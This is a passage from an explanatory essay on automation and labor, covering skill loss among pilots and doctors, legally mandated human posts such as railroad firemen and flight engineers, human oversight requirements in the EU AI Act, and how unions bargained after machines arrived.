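Airline flying offers better evidence on the loss of skill, because autopilots have handled most of a typical flight for decades. Computers have also taken over much of what flight engineers used to monitor. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots' hand flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognizing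 a failed instrument. Pilots who said they let their minds wander while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) found a clearer loss of manual skill when they had 126 airline pilots fly a simulated landing approach by hand. Short-haul pilots, who make many more landings, flew more accurately than long-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. The two studies differ on how well pilots keep their hand-flying skills, but both suggest that years in a job do not preserve a skill that people no longer use there.

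A 2025 study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, suggests that AI can have a similar effect on doctors. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

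All 19 doctors were experienced, so a fall of a fifth within months is striking. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and patients or workloads may have changed between the two periods. It also measured only how doctors performed with the AI off. In randomized trials, doctors have generally found more adenomas with AI than without it, so patients may still benefit as long as the AI is available.

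### Practice, simulators and better displays

As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, if that was impractical, practice on a simulator. Simulators let people rehearse failures that would be too dangerous to create in a real plant, but designers can't program faults they haven't anticipated.

Training affects how well people handle surprises. In another simulator study, Casner and colleagues (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots responded well when the emergency happened just as it did in their regular training, but more slowly and less consistently when it came as a surprise. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) then tested a remedy with 20 pilots. Those who had practiced with varied and unpredictable scenarios coped better with a surprise than those who had practiced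 the same maneuvers in a fixed order.

Better displays have produced some of the largest improvements. Jamie Errington and colleagues (2005) compared two control rooms at a Canadian ethylene plant, one with conventional screens and the other with screens designed around how operators diagnose problems. In simulated faults, operators with the new screens solved 96 percent of the problems, compared with 70 percent for the others, and they took 41 percent less time. They spotted 48 percent of the faults before an alarm sounded, while the others spotted 10 percent. The researchers belonged to an industry group that promoted such designs, and the two crews may have differed in other ways, but the gains were large and the participants were practicing operators.

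Automation can also be worthwhile even if operators lose skill. If a new control system cuts faults by 90 percent and operators become twice as likely to mishandle each one, the plant still has 80 percent fewer mishandled faults. The remaining ones can be very serious, though. The National Academy of Sciences cites the accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 as cases in which operators' first responses made matters worse.

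These remedies all cost money, and the expense is hardest to defend when nothing has gone wrong for years. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. An employer who automates to save on labor has little reason to pay for that training unless accidents are expensive or a regulator insists. The law requires airlines to give pilots regular simulator sessions, but there is no such requirement for most people who supervise software.

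## Human posts required by law or contract

The law requires airlines to have two pilots on large passenger jets, however good the autopilot is. Such a rule applies regardless of cost, whereas cost decided whether people kept weaving cloth or sewing shirts by hand. A job protected this way can last for decades after its original purpose is gone.

The public benefits from a required post if the person in it prevents accidents. The worker gets a wage, often higher than they could earn elsewhere, because the employer cannot cut the job when the wage gets too high. Employers would usually rather save the money, but they can also benefit if the worker takes the blame for failures that better equipment would have prevented.

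For the public, the post is worth its cost if:

accidents prevented per trip × cost of an accident > cost of the person per trip

Suppose a second worker costs $300 a trip and a serious accident costs $30 million. Hiring the worker is worth the money if it prevents one accident in every 100,000 trips. But a company that ran 100,000 trips without the second worker would expect only one extra accident, and nobody could tell whether it was just bad luck. Neither side in a dispute over such a post can prove its case, so the outcome depends heavily on which side has to.

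### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The fireman on a steam locomotive shoveled coal and tended the fire, work that a diesel locomotive doesn't require. When the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad bought its streamlined diesel Zephyrs in the 1930s, it put one engineer in each cab, according to Time magazine. Instead of a second man, it installed a "dead man's control", which stopped the train if the engineer let go of the throttle. The railroad's 1927 contract required two men in every ordinary locomotive but did not cover the Zephyrs.

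The firemen's union set out to close this gap across the country. The *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 208* (1985), by one of the panels that presidents appoint to head off rail strikes, describes what followed. In February 1937, most of the nation's railroads agreed to put a fireman on nearly every diesel. This cost them little at the time because they had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives. Six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee owned no diesels.

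The agreement exempted engines under 90,000 pounds, and General Electric was soon selling a 44-ton switching engine, just under the limit. In 1950 the union got the railroads to restrict this exemption to yard engines already in service.

Diesels had replaced steam by about 1960. The union argued that firemen still kept a lookout, made repairs on the road and could help if something happened to the engineer. After 13 months of study, a presidential commission concluded in 1962 that freight and yard diesels did not need firemen. It gave particular weight to a similar finding in Canada, where the union had since agreed to let railroads run these trains without them. The next year another panel proposed that the union have to show that removing a fireman would unduly endanger or burden other workers.

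To prevent a national strike, Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration in 1963, the first time it had done so in peacetime. Time reported that the arbitrators had ruled almost all of the 33,000 firemen on freight and yard diesels "not necessary", but the arbitrators found no evidence for the charge that firemen did nothing, and called it irresponsible. Still, a brakeman already rode in the cab of most freight trains and could keep watch. For yard engines, the award relied on the Burlington's old solution and allowed an engine to run without a fireman only if it had a working dead-man control, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969).

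The award let the union keep firemen on 10 percent of freight and yard jobs. Firemen with more than ten years' service kept their right to engine work. Those with two to ten years kept theirs too, unless the railroad moved them to a comparable job with guaranteed earnings for five years. Most of the recent hires got severance pay and had to leave. The railroads eliminated about 18,000 jobs in two years.

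When the award expired, the union tried to get those jobs back. According to the *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 177* (1970), the railroads told the board that this would cost $233 million a year, or about $12,900 a job. The average American factory worker earned around $6,700 in 1969. The railroads' figure probably includes benefits, but firemen were clearly well paid. The railroads also stressed that their total bill for firemen would reach $412 million, about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income. They were already paying $179 million of that, so the increase alone was a little over a third of net operating income. This was still a very large sum for jobs that several panels had found unnecessary.

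The union's experts now presented charts linking a rise in accident rates to the loss of firemen, and medical witnesses described the stress on engineers who worked alone. The railroads replied that the accident figures had little or nothing to do with firemen. The board found the new evidence too weak to overturn the earlier conclusions.

Under a 1972 agreement, firemen became trainees for the engineer's job. About 5,000 firemen's jobs remained in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*, and a union spokesman defended them as the source of future engineers. By then, deregulation had exposed the railroads to more competition from trucks. Board No. 208 recommended eliminating the post by not replacing firemen who left, and the union accepted this in October 1985.

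The fireman's post outlasted steam by about 25 years. The board credited the last 22 of those years to the union's bargaining. Later wage agreements gave engineers some of the savings by paying them an extra $4 a day for working without a fireman.

### Elevator operators

Early elevator operators opened and closed the doors, controlled the speed and stopped the car level with the floor. A passenger who misjudged the gap could fall. New York's 1911 building code capped elevator speed at 700 feet a minute, a limit that ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* attributes to the capability of human operators. The limit became unworkable as buildings grew taller in the late 1920s.

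Inventors had tried to do without the operator much earlier. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes push-button systems that the engineer Charles Ongley patented in 1889. Busy office buildings still needed operators to manage the crowd. A later article in the series describes "dual control" elevators, which ran automatically when traffic was light and had an operator during the morning, noon and evening rush.

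Automatic doors arrived in 1948, and a Dallas office building installed the first modern operatorless elevator in 1950, according to an engineer quoted on The Health Care Blog. After that, the argument for keeping operators was largely that they reassured passengers. The elevator historian Lee Gray, quoted by Gizmodo, said people walked into the new cars, looked around and walked back out to find the operator. According to a news report republished by Realtime1960s (1963), some women in New York refused to board an empty car, and some landlords installed television cameras. The police had no figures showing that automatic elevators had increased crime.

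Elevator operators had weaker protection than the firemen. They had no national contract, and each landlord could decide when to modernize. A costly 1945 strike in New York gave landlords another reason to do so. By the operators' union president's count, the city had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963. Bessen found that elevator operator was the only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census whose disappearance he could attribute mainly to automation.

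A few elevator operators still work in New York's grandest apartment buildings. CityRealty's *Necessities of Days Past, the Mysteries of Today* notes that they share a union with doormen, whose 2022 contract was to bring typical pay to about $62,000 a year by 2026. That is about a fifth above the median for all US workers. The residents who pay for the operators want the service, so the operators are more like Harris Tweed weavers than diesel firemen.

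### Flight engineers

Pan American began carrying a mechanic on some of its aircraft in 1933 to make repairs in flight or at remote stops. Two years later, the flight engineer had his own station on the airline's flying boats. By 1947 the airlines were arguing that this work was unnecessary on domestic routes. The pilots' and engineers' unions replied that four-engine aircraft, heavier traffic and constant radio communication had made the cockpit too busy for two people.

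In 1948 the unions won a Civil Aeronautics Board rule requiring a flight engineer on aircraft with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. Weight was easy to check, but it was a crude measure of the crew's workload. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced this rule with an assessment of workload and approved the DC-9 jet for two pilots.

On large propeller aircraft and early jets, the flight engineer managed the fuel, electrical and pressure systems from a panel that the pilots could not easily operate while flying. But a rule requiring a third crew member did not necessarily protect the engineers' jobs, because pilots wanted the third seat for themselves. In 1961 the National Mediation Board ruled in the pilots' favor in a dispute at one airline. The third seat became many pilots' first airline job, with lower pay than the other two seats and a good chance of promotion.

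Union contracts kept a third crew member on some aircraft that the law allowed two pilots to fly. The Boeing 737 was approved for two pilots in 1967, but United Airlines flew it with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. *Aviation's Safeguard*, from ALPA, the main US pilots' union, describes the third person as a safeguard in case a pilot fell ill or the workload suddenly rose. Arbitrators tried to match crew size to flying conditions. In 1971 one allowed Aloha Airlines to use two-person crews because it flew in good weather and light traffic. In 1973 another required three-person crews at Wien Air Alaska.

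The dispute peaked in 1980, when the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger version of the DC-9, to fly with two pilots. President Reagan appointed a task force to review the decision, and the pilots' union agreed to accept its verdict. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) found in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* that studies by manufacturers and unions tended to support the side that produced them, so the three compiled their own record of 230 accidents on US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980.

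| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The big difference in the top row came mostly from passengers hurt by turbulence on Boeing 747s, which is unrelated to crew size. For the 74 accidents in which investigators listed the crew as a cause or factor, two-person crews look slightly safer per departure but considerably less safe per hour. The rates imply that two-person crews' flights averaged just under an hour, compared with 1.8 hours for three-person crews. McLucas and colleagues preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports, and they found no statistically significant difference in crew-related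 accidents.

The task force also looked at near collisions that three-person crews had reported and had noticed in time to avoid. The third person saw the other aircraft first in 37 percent of them. That is close to the one-third we would expect if all three were equally likely to see it first, so it is not strong evidence for a third crew member. It does not show how often the two pilots would have missed the other aircraft altogether. Voluntary reports also suggested that two-person crews strayed from their assigned altitude more often, but the task force considered this data too unreliable to settle the matter.

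McLucas and colleagues concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third crew member was not justified on the new Boeing and Airbus jets either. They thought airlines should relieve overloaded crews by removing distractions, such as calls about passengers' needs. Jets with two-person crews had by then made more than 19 million departures, so their task force had far more evidence than the railroad panels.

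Eastern Air Lines agreed under union pressure to keep a third person in the cockpit of the Boeing 757, but later dropped the plan. Flight engineers kept working on older jets until airlines retired the planes. Some still worked on passenger flights half a century after airlines first argued that domestic routes did not need flight engineers.

### One-person trains

Freight train crews shrank from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Railroads are now trying to remove another person from the cab. The engineer drives the train, while the conductor is in charge of the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical trouble.

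Regulators took up the question of train crew size after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not establish that a second crew member would have prevented the derailment. In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration dropped a proposed crew-size rule, saying that its accident data did not show one-person trains to be less safe. A court overturned that decision, and in 2024 the agency issued a rule that generally requires two people.

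Under the 2024 rule, a large railroad that wants to run a train with one person must submit a risk assessment and convince the agency that this would be at least as safe as using two. Smaller railroads can often go ahead after giving notice, provided they follow safety rules and carry no hazardous materials. They must also fit an alerter, a modern relative of the dead-man control. The alerter sounds an alarm and then brakes the train if the engineer stops responding.

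The agency defended the rule with evidence that accidents caused by human error became over 40 percent more frequent between 2013 and 2022, and that some freight trains were now nearly three miles long. Most trains had at least two people aboard throughout that period, so the increase is weak evidence about one-person crews. The more direct argument for a second crew member is that someone has to climb down to set a hand brake or inspect a damaged car, and on a very long train this can leave the cab empty.

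More than 98.5 percent of about 13,500 public comments supported the rule. Reuters links the rule to the attention that followed a 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, in which a train with three people aboard spilled toxic chemicals.

On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the two-person crew rule 2-1. The majority held that a safety agency does not need "gold-standard quantitative data" before it acts. National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objects that one-person trains have been running safely and that no substantial data support requiring a second person. Too few one-person trains have run to settle the question, so the record is consistent with both positions. The second crew post still has unusually broad political support. The Biden administration wrote the rule, and the engineers' union, BLET, credited the Trump administration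 with defending it.

### Airliners with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly during the cruise while the other rests, and some engineers envisage airliners with a single pilot and support from the ground. As of 2026, the rules allow neither on large passenger jets. *Single-pilot airline operations* cites international regulations that set a minimum of two pilots, and a British law that requires two on any public transport aircraft above 5,700 kilograms. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show that one-pilot cruising in current cockpits is as safe as ordinary flying.

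Pilots' unions argue that pilots prevent far more accidents than anyone records. Cleared to Dream's white paper *Reduced Crew Operations*, which makes this case, estimates that 99.9994 percent of malfunctions in which pilots step in end without an accident. That is good evidence for having pilots but poor evidence for how many a flight needs, because there are almost no single-pilot airline flights to compare with.

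Pilot incapacity is a stronger reason to be cautious. A dead-man control could replace the fireman because a stopped train is usually safe, but an aircraft has to keep flying until a person or a machine lands it. No machine on board an airliner can yet fully take over the second pilot's job. Some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot collapses, and a proven system of this kind for airliners would remove much of the argument for a second pilot.

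### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies the same idea to software. Article 14 covers systems the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run power grids. Developers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use.

The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system. The law specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

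Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and elevators. There is therefore no enforcement record yet.

Unlike a crew-size rule, the article generally does not set a required number of people. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. For everything else, a company could assign one person to 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each.

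In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the best-known account of what can go wrong with such a job and introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and the company behind it.

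One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots stalled an aircraft that could otherwise fly. They made serious mistakes, but Elish pointed out that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions and then returned control to them without warning.

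A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits her argument even more closely. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The safety operator had been looking at a phone. Uber had set the car's factory-installed emergency braking to stay off during automated driving, and months earlier it had cut its test crews from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

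Federal accident investigators also criticized Uber's safety practices and its failure to guard against operators' inattention, a problem researchers had known about since the wartime radar studies. Uber settled with the victim's family and ended its tests in Arizona. Whether the operator serves as a crumple zone thus depends partly on who assigns the blame. Accident investigators can trace a failure through years of company decisions, but a criminal court may find it much easier to convict the person in the driver's seat.

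In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. He also argued that requirements that don't work can do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. Green thinks that before agencies use an algorithm, they should have to show that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

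Defenders of Article 14 can reply that its drafters had this danger in mind. Its duties fall on the companies that build and use the system, which face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The overseer has no comparable liability under the act. The computer scientist Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. By that standard, someone who only clicks "approve" is not providing the oversight the law requires, so the company has broken the rule.

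They can also point out that a rejected job applicant gains little from a perfectly documented algorithm if nobody at the company has the authority to reverse its decision. The political scientist and lawyer Johann Laux, who takes the critics' evidence seriously, proposed in 2023 that institutions treat overseers as fallible too, for example by having several people review a decision and by checking the reviewers' work.

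This is a good answer to the claim that human oversight must always be a sham, but it depends on regulators checking more than the job title. They would need to know how many cases each overseer handles, how often overseers overrule the system, and whether managers penalize them for the delays this causes. Companies have an obvious reason to spend little on the role. The firemen's contract gave the union something to bargain over because it required a particular worker in every cab, but Article 14 lets an employer add oversight to an existing job without extra pay and reassign it if the first person objects too often.

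## When the remaining workers could bargain

A contract kept the diesel firemen in the cab after their work had gone. Other workers had bargaining power because production stopped without them, and some lost it once managers could run the machines. How much they could win depended more on the losses their absence would cause than on how many of them were left.

### A simple bargaining formula

Economists often describe the outcome of wage bargaining with a formula like this:

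wage = outside pay + worker's share × employer's loss

Outside pay is what the worker could earn elsewhere. The employer's loss is what the company would lose without the worker, minus the outside pay it would save. The worker's share is between 0 and 1 and depends partly on how long each side can hold out. The second part of the formula is the worker's rent.

When workers bargain together, they can threaten a full stoppage and divide what they win. Suppose 600 people run a plant, each could earn $200 a day elsewhere, and a stoppage costs the owner $60,000 a day. If they win a quarter of that amount, they gain $15,000 a day, or $25 each, for a daily wage of $225.

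Automation then cuts the workforce to 60. If those 60 can still stop the plant, the same $15,000 comes to $250 each, and the wage rises to $450. But if managers can keep the plant at 95 percent of normal output during a strike, the owner loses only about $3,000 a day, and the wage is $212.50, less than half as much for workers with the same skills.

Even in the better case, the remaining workers win the same total sum as before and divide it among a tenth as many people. The 540 who left get none of it.

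A small group of workers can have a lot of bargaining power if it can act alone. In the early 1960s, pilots, flight engineers and navigators belonged to separate unions, and Killingsworth noted that a strike by any one of them usually grounded the airline's planes. When small computers replaced navigators on some overseas flights, the navigators' union used its strike threat to win generous severance pay, but it could not save the jobs.

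### Printers take over the Linotype

Until the late 1880s, compositors set newspapers by picking metal letters out of a case, much as they had for four hundred years. The Linotype let an operator type at a keyboard while the machine cast whole lines of type. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, estimated that one operator did the work of four hand compositors. By 1904 the United States and Canada had about 7,500 of these machines, many running two or three shifts, and together they could do the work of 36,000 hand compositors.

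The International Typographical Union settled its policy on typesetting machines in 1888 and 1889, when fewer than 100 were in use. It accepted the Linotype but insisted that only trained printers operate it. Local unions agreed to lower pay while printers learned, so that employers could afford to retrain their own staff, and some locals bought or rented machines for members to practice on. For most of the 1890s, the union barred apprentices from the machines until late in their training, which saved the openings for printers who had lost work setting type by hand.

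The union also advised its locals not to accept lower pay for hand work to compete with the machine. Its president warned in 1894 that competing this way would require pay cuts of 40 to 60 percent, and that a printer could then live better in almost any unskilled job.

Machine operators did well. In the ten largest American cities, the average union day rate rose from about 40 cents an hour for hand composition in 1891 to 51 cents an hour for machine work in 1904. Because the usual working day fell from ten hours to eight, minimum daily pay rose only from $3.96 to $4.08, but half of New York's newspaper operators earned more than the minimum. By 1904 the union had organized 92.5 percent of the people who worked on the machines, a larger share than in any other branch of the trade.

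Other printers lost their jobs. Fifteen New York offices that had installed 293 machines cut their printing staff from 1,512 to 968 by 1895. Older compositors who could not work fast enough at the keyboard suffered most. From about 1897, cheaper typesetting led publishers to print so much more that the added work outweighed the labor the machines saved.

Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, credited this outcome to the union's strength. The economist John Commons also believed the union had kept out girls who could have learned the machine in three months. Barnett thought the printers' skill mattered more. Employers in several cities had tried untrained operators and given up. Nonunion offices, which could hire anyone, also nearly always chose printers. A Linotype cost about as much to own whether its operator was fast or slow, so a good operator was worth a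 high wage.

This is strong evidence that publishers wanted printers at the keyboard, but it doesn't show that they would have paid printers as much, or given them an eight-hour day, without a union. A newspaper that misses its deadline loses that day's sales, and publishers feared a boycott by union supporters. Publishers could concede the shorter day more easily because they needed their largest crews only in the last hours before printing.

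The union's control also affected which printers benefited. Women made up about 15 percent of American printers in 1900 but 5 percent of machine operators in 1904. *Defending "The Art Preservative"*, a history of the printing unions, describes the Linotype as a crisis for male control of typesetting and notes that the union secured the machines for its mostly male members.

Linotype operators kept their trade for about eighty years. In 1974 New York's newspaper printers accepted computerized typesetting in return for lifetime job guarantees, and the New York Times last used its Linotypes in 1978.

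### Stonecutters and bottle blowers

Barnett's other cases had worse outcomes, although they also involved strong unions. The stone planer, which smoothed and shaped building stone, did the work of seven or eight people with hammers and chisels. In June 1899, stonecutters in Chicago forced every planer in the city to stop, and their national union then tried to keep planed stone out of cities that had no planers.

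The ban failed because contractors could have the stone planed near the quarry and shipped to the building site. Union members in the quarry towns wanted that work and often ignored the ban. Employers also organized rival unions that accepted the machines. The national union dropped its restrictions in 1908, and by 1915 planers and other new tools had displaced about half of the country's stonecutters. Most employers trained laborers on the job to run the planers.

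Wages held up surprisingly well for the stonecutters who remained. Barnett's wage tables imply that their hourly pay rose about 29 percent between 1900 and 1914, compared with 30 percent for granite cutters and 42 percent for bricklayers. Other building unions helped the stonecutters enforce their rates even while many were out of work.

Glass-bottle blowers had less success with pay. They had accepted an earlier machine that still needed a skilled operator, and by 1905 its operators earned as much as hand blowers. The Owens machine, introduced that year, drew glass from the furnace and formed the bottle automatically. According to the company, the labor for a gross of pint beer bottles cost 10 cents by machine and $1.47 by hand. The machine's attendants earned 20 cents an hour, while a blower made about $7 a day. At first, the blowers' union did not seek these jobs for its members because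 the jobs were few and the pay was low.

Starting in 1909, the union agreed to several cuts in the rates for hand-blown bottles, which saved some jobs for a while. But the number of blowers and skilled machine operators fell from almost 10,000 in 1907 to about 1,500 in 1924. The blowers still averaged around $7 a day in 1924, although union wage rates in general had more than doubled since 1907.

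Some of the displaced machine operators became monitors. In 1918 a few were watching new automatic feeding devices in Kansas City for 35 cents an hour, or $4.20 for a twelve-hour day. Operating the older machines could pay $8 for eight hours, but it was hard piecework, and some men preferred an easy job in the same town to looking for skilled work elsewhere. In 1919 the union won a minimum rate of 60 cents and preference for its members in hiring. Barnett estimated that about a third of the 2,000 machine operators employed in 1917 found work on these devices.

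He concluded that unions had been much better at protecting the pay of the workers who stayed than at saving jobs. Job losses depended mostly on how much labor a machine saved, how quickly it spread and how much more of the product people bought. Four cases are too few to prove this, but the stonecutters' experience fits it well.

### Guarantees on the docks

Large gangs of dockworkers used to load ships piece by piece. Killingsworth observed in 1962 that "automation" on the US East Coast docks mainly meant containers, which people could pack and unpack away from the waterfront.

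The West Coast longshoremen's union had shared control of hiring with employers since the 1930s. Its rules limited the weight of each load, set the size of gangs and sometimes required men to handle the same cargo twice. In 1960 the union gave up many of these rules in the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. In return, employers promised about $29 million over five and a half years. They also agreed not to lay off fully registered longshoremen because of the changes, and to top up their weekly pay if mechanization left them short of work. A man with 25 years on the docks would receive $7,920 when he retired.

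The guarantees did not cover casual workers or those with only partial registration. Trade grew so quickly that employers never had to top up anyone's weekly pay. The economist Paul Hartman later estimated that employers saved far more than the agreement cost them, so the union may have accepted too little money for giving up its rules. The union struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, partly over who would pack and unpack containers.

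But the union kept its role in hiring, and with it much of its bargaining power. According to the employers' association, full-time registered dockworkers on the West Coast earned an average of about $195,000 in 2021.

About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike at East and Gulf Coast ports on October 1, 2024. They returned after three days with an agreement to raise the top basic wage from $39 to $63 an hour over six years. The two sides postponed the issue of automation and settled it in January 2025. The new contract, which runs until 2030, bars fully automated equipment. Ports can add partly automated machinery if they meet staffing conditions, which press reports at the time described as at least one new dockworker for each added crane.

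Before the strike, the Conference Board, a business research group, estimated that a week's stoppage would cost the US economy $3.78 billion. That is $540 million a day, or $12,000 for each striker, who earned at most $312 in basic pay for an eight-hour day. Most of the cost would have fallen on importers, exporters and their customers rather than on the port employers. But those wider losses put pressure on politicians, which can give a union bargaining power. The Biden administration publicly urged employers to improve their offer, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, backed the union on automation in December 2024.

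### Refineries that kept running

Oil refinery operators often had less leverage than the 60 workers in the example, although a refinery is also an expensive plant with few workers, because their supervisors knew how to run the equipment.

*The Sixties*, a local history of Shell's Wood River refinery in Illinois, describes a strike that 2,100 workers from 13 unions began in August 1962. The strike stopped production completely for two months. Supervisors then got the plant partly running again, and the strikers went back the following February, except for 300 whom the company had laid off. The strike probably cost Shell less as it went on, while the strikers' savings ran down.

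Workers at Shell's complex in Deer Park, Texas, struck for eleven months in the same period but could not persuade the company that it had cut too many jobs. According to Texas Monthly, the complex's workforce fell from 3,000 to 1,500 between 1958 and 1963. By the late 1970s, the union could pay strikers only about $20 a week, for at most five months. Some Shell managers thought a strike might be a good chance to weaken the union.

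In 1988 almost 2,000 workers struck Mobil refineries in California, Texas and Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *2,000 Mobil Refinery Workers Walk Out in Three-State Strike* reported that managers and supervisors kept all three running. At the Torrance refinery in California, about 300 of them took over from 450 strikers. The union warned that this was unsafe, and the company pointed to its record during a three-month strike in 1980.

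Later disputes had similar results. During a 2015 strike at about a dozen refineries, the owners kept nearly all of them open. Tesoro shut its refinery in Martinez, California, but part of that plant was already down for maintenance. In 2021 ExxonMobil locked out about 650 workers at its refinery in Beaumont, Texas, which had been part of the 1988 strike, and ran the plant without them for ten months.

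The 1988 dispute in California and Texas was mainly about who counted as a manager. Mobil wanted to move key control-room jobs out of the union, including 40 at Torrance. It argued that operators of the new computerized controls at Beaumont would make decisions that had always belonged to management. Moving these jobs out of the union would also have given the company more people who could run a refinery during the next strike.

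In an earlier case described by Killingsworth, a company automated a mixing machine at a rubber plant and gave the job of monitoring the controls to a supervisor, who spent nearly all his time on other work. The union objected, but an arbitrator sided with the company because supervisors had long done similar monitoring there. In 1961 the rubber workers' union got two large companies to promise not to use automation as a reason to take jobs out of the union.

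Refinery workers were well paid even though their strikes were weak. Operators at Deer Park had a basic wage of $9.23 an hour in 1978, when the average American factory worker earned a little over $6. Even janitors made $7.50, so skill cannot explain all of the difference. Running a refinery with tired supervisors during a strike still means postponing repairs and risking more accidents. Shell may also have paid well because labor was a small part of its costs and it wanted careful people around dangerous equipment.

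A nearby fertilizer plant owned by Olin had the same union local but paid a dollar an hour less. It had only 330 workers, so Olin could have replaced them fairly easily, and the plant added little to Olin's profits. The union asked for a raise of $1.25 an hour and settled for 75 cents. The workers had not struck since 1949.

### What separated the cases

| Workers | Control of entry | Speed of replacement | Cost of a stoppage | Union in place before the machine |
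|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype operators | Largely the union | Slow, since untrained operators did poorly | A lost day's newspaper | Yes |
| West Coast dockworkers | Union and employers jointly | Slow | Idle ships and delayed cargo | Yes |
| Refinery operators | The company | Immediate in some strikes, two months at Wood River | High until supervisors took over | Usually |
| Owens machine attendants | The company | Fast | Lost output until a replacement arrived | Yes, but for blowers rather than attendants |

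How quickly employers could replace the remaining workers best explains the differences in their bargaining power. A stopped refinery loses a great deal of money, and refinery unions were well established by the time computerized controls arrived, but neither fact helped workers much if supervisors could take over their jobs. Controlling who can enter a trade helps workers largely because it slows replacement. The mule minders in Lancashire's cotton mills had this advantage because they decided who learned the job.

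Organizing early helped unions influence how employers defined the new jobs. Ford tried to create a maintenance job for automated equipment that combined the duties of seven skilled trades. Ford succeeded at a new plant, where it had set up the job before the union arrived, and the union could not remove the job afterward. At an older plant, the union refused to allow it. The printers were even better prepared, with a policy on the Linotype before most publishers had bought one. Many of the people who label data for AI companies, by contrast, are trying to organize after those companies have set the terms of the work.

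The bargaining power of someone who approves an AI system's output depends mainly on what happens when that person stops working. Reviewers have considerable power if the company can't release anything without a qualified reviewer's approval and few people are qualified, but very little if a manager can approve the backlog or the company can release the output unchecked for a week.

### Why high pay attracts machines

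Bargaining power can also cause a job to be automated sooner. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that when companies could automate many different tasks, they have the most reason to automate those in which workers earn rents, meaning wages above what those workers could earn elsewhere.

Suppose two equally productive workers could each earn $20 an hour elsewhere, but one is now paid $20 and the other $27. A machine that does either job for $24 an hour would replace only the second worker. The company would save $3 an hour, but the economy would lose $4, because it would spend $24 on a machine to free up labor worth $20 in other jobs.

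To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the 500 groups of American workers from *Tasks At Work*, again between 1980 and 2016. They estimated how much of each industry's decline in labor's share of income was due to robots, specialized machinery and software. They then assigned the lost tasks to groups according to how much routine work each group had done in those industries.

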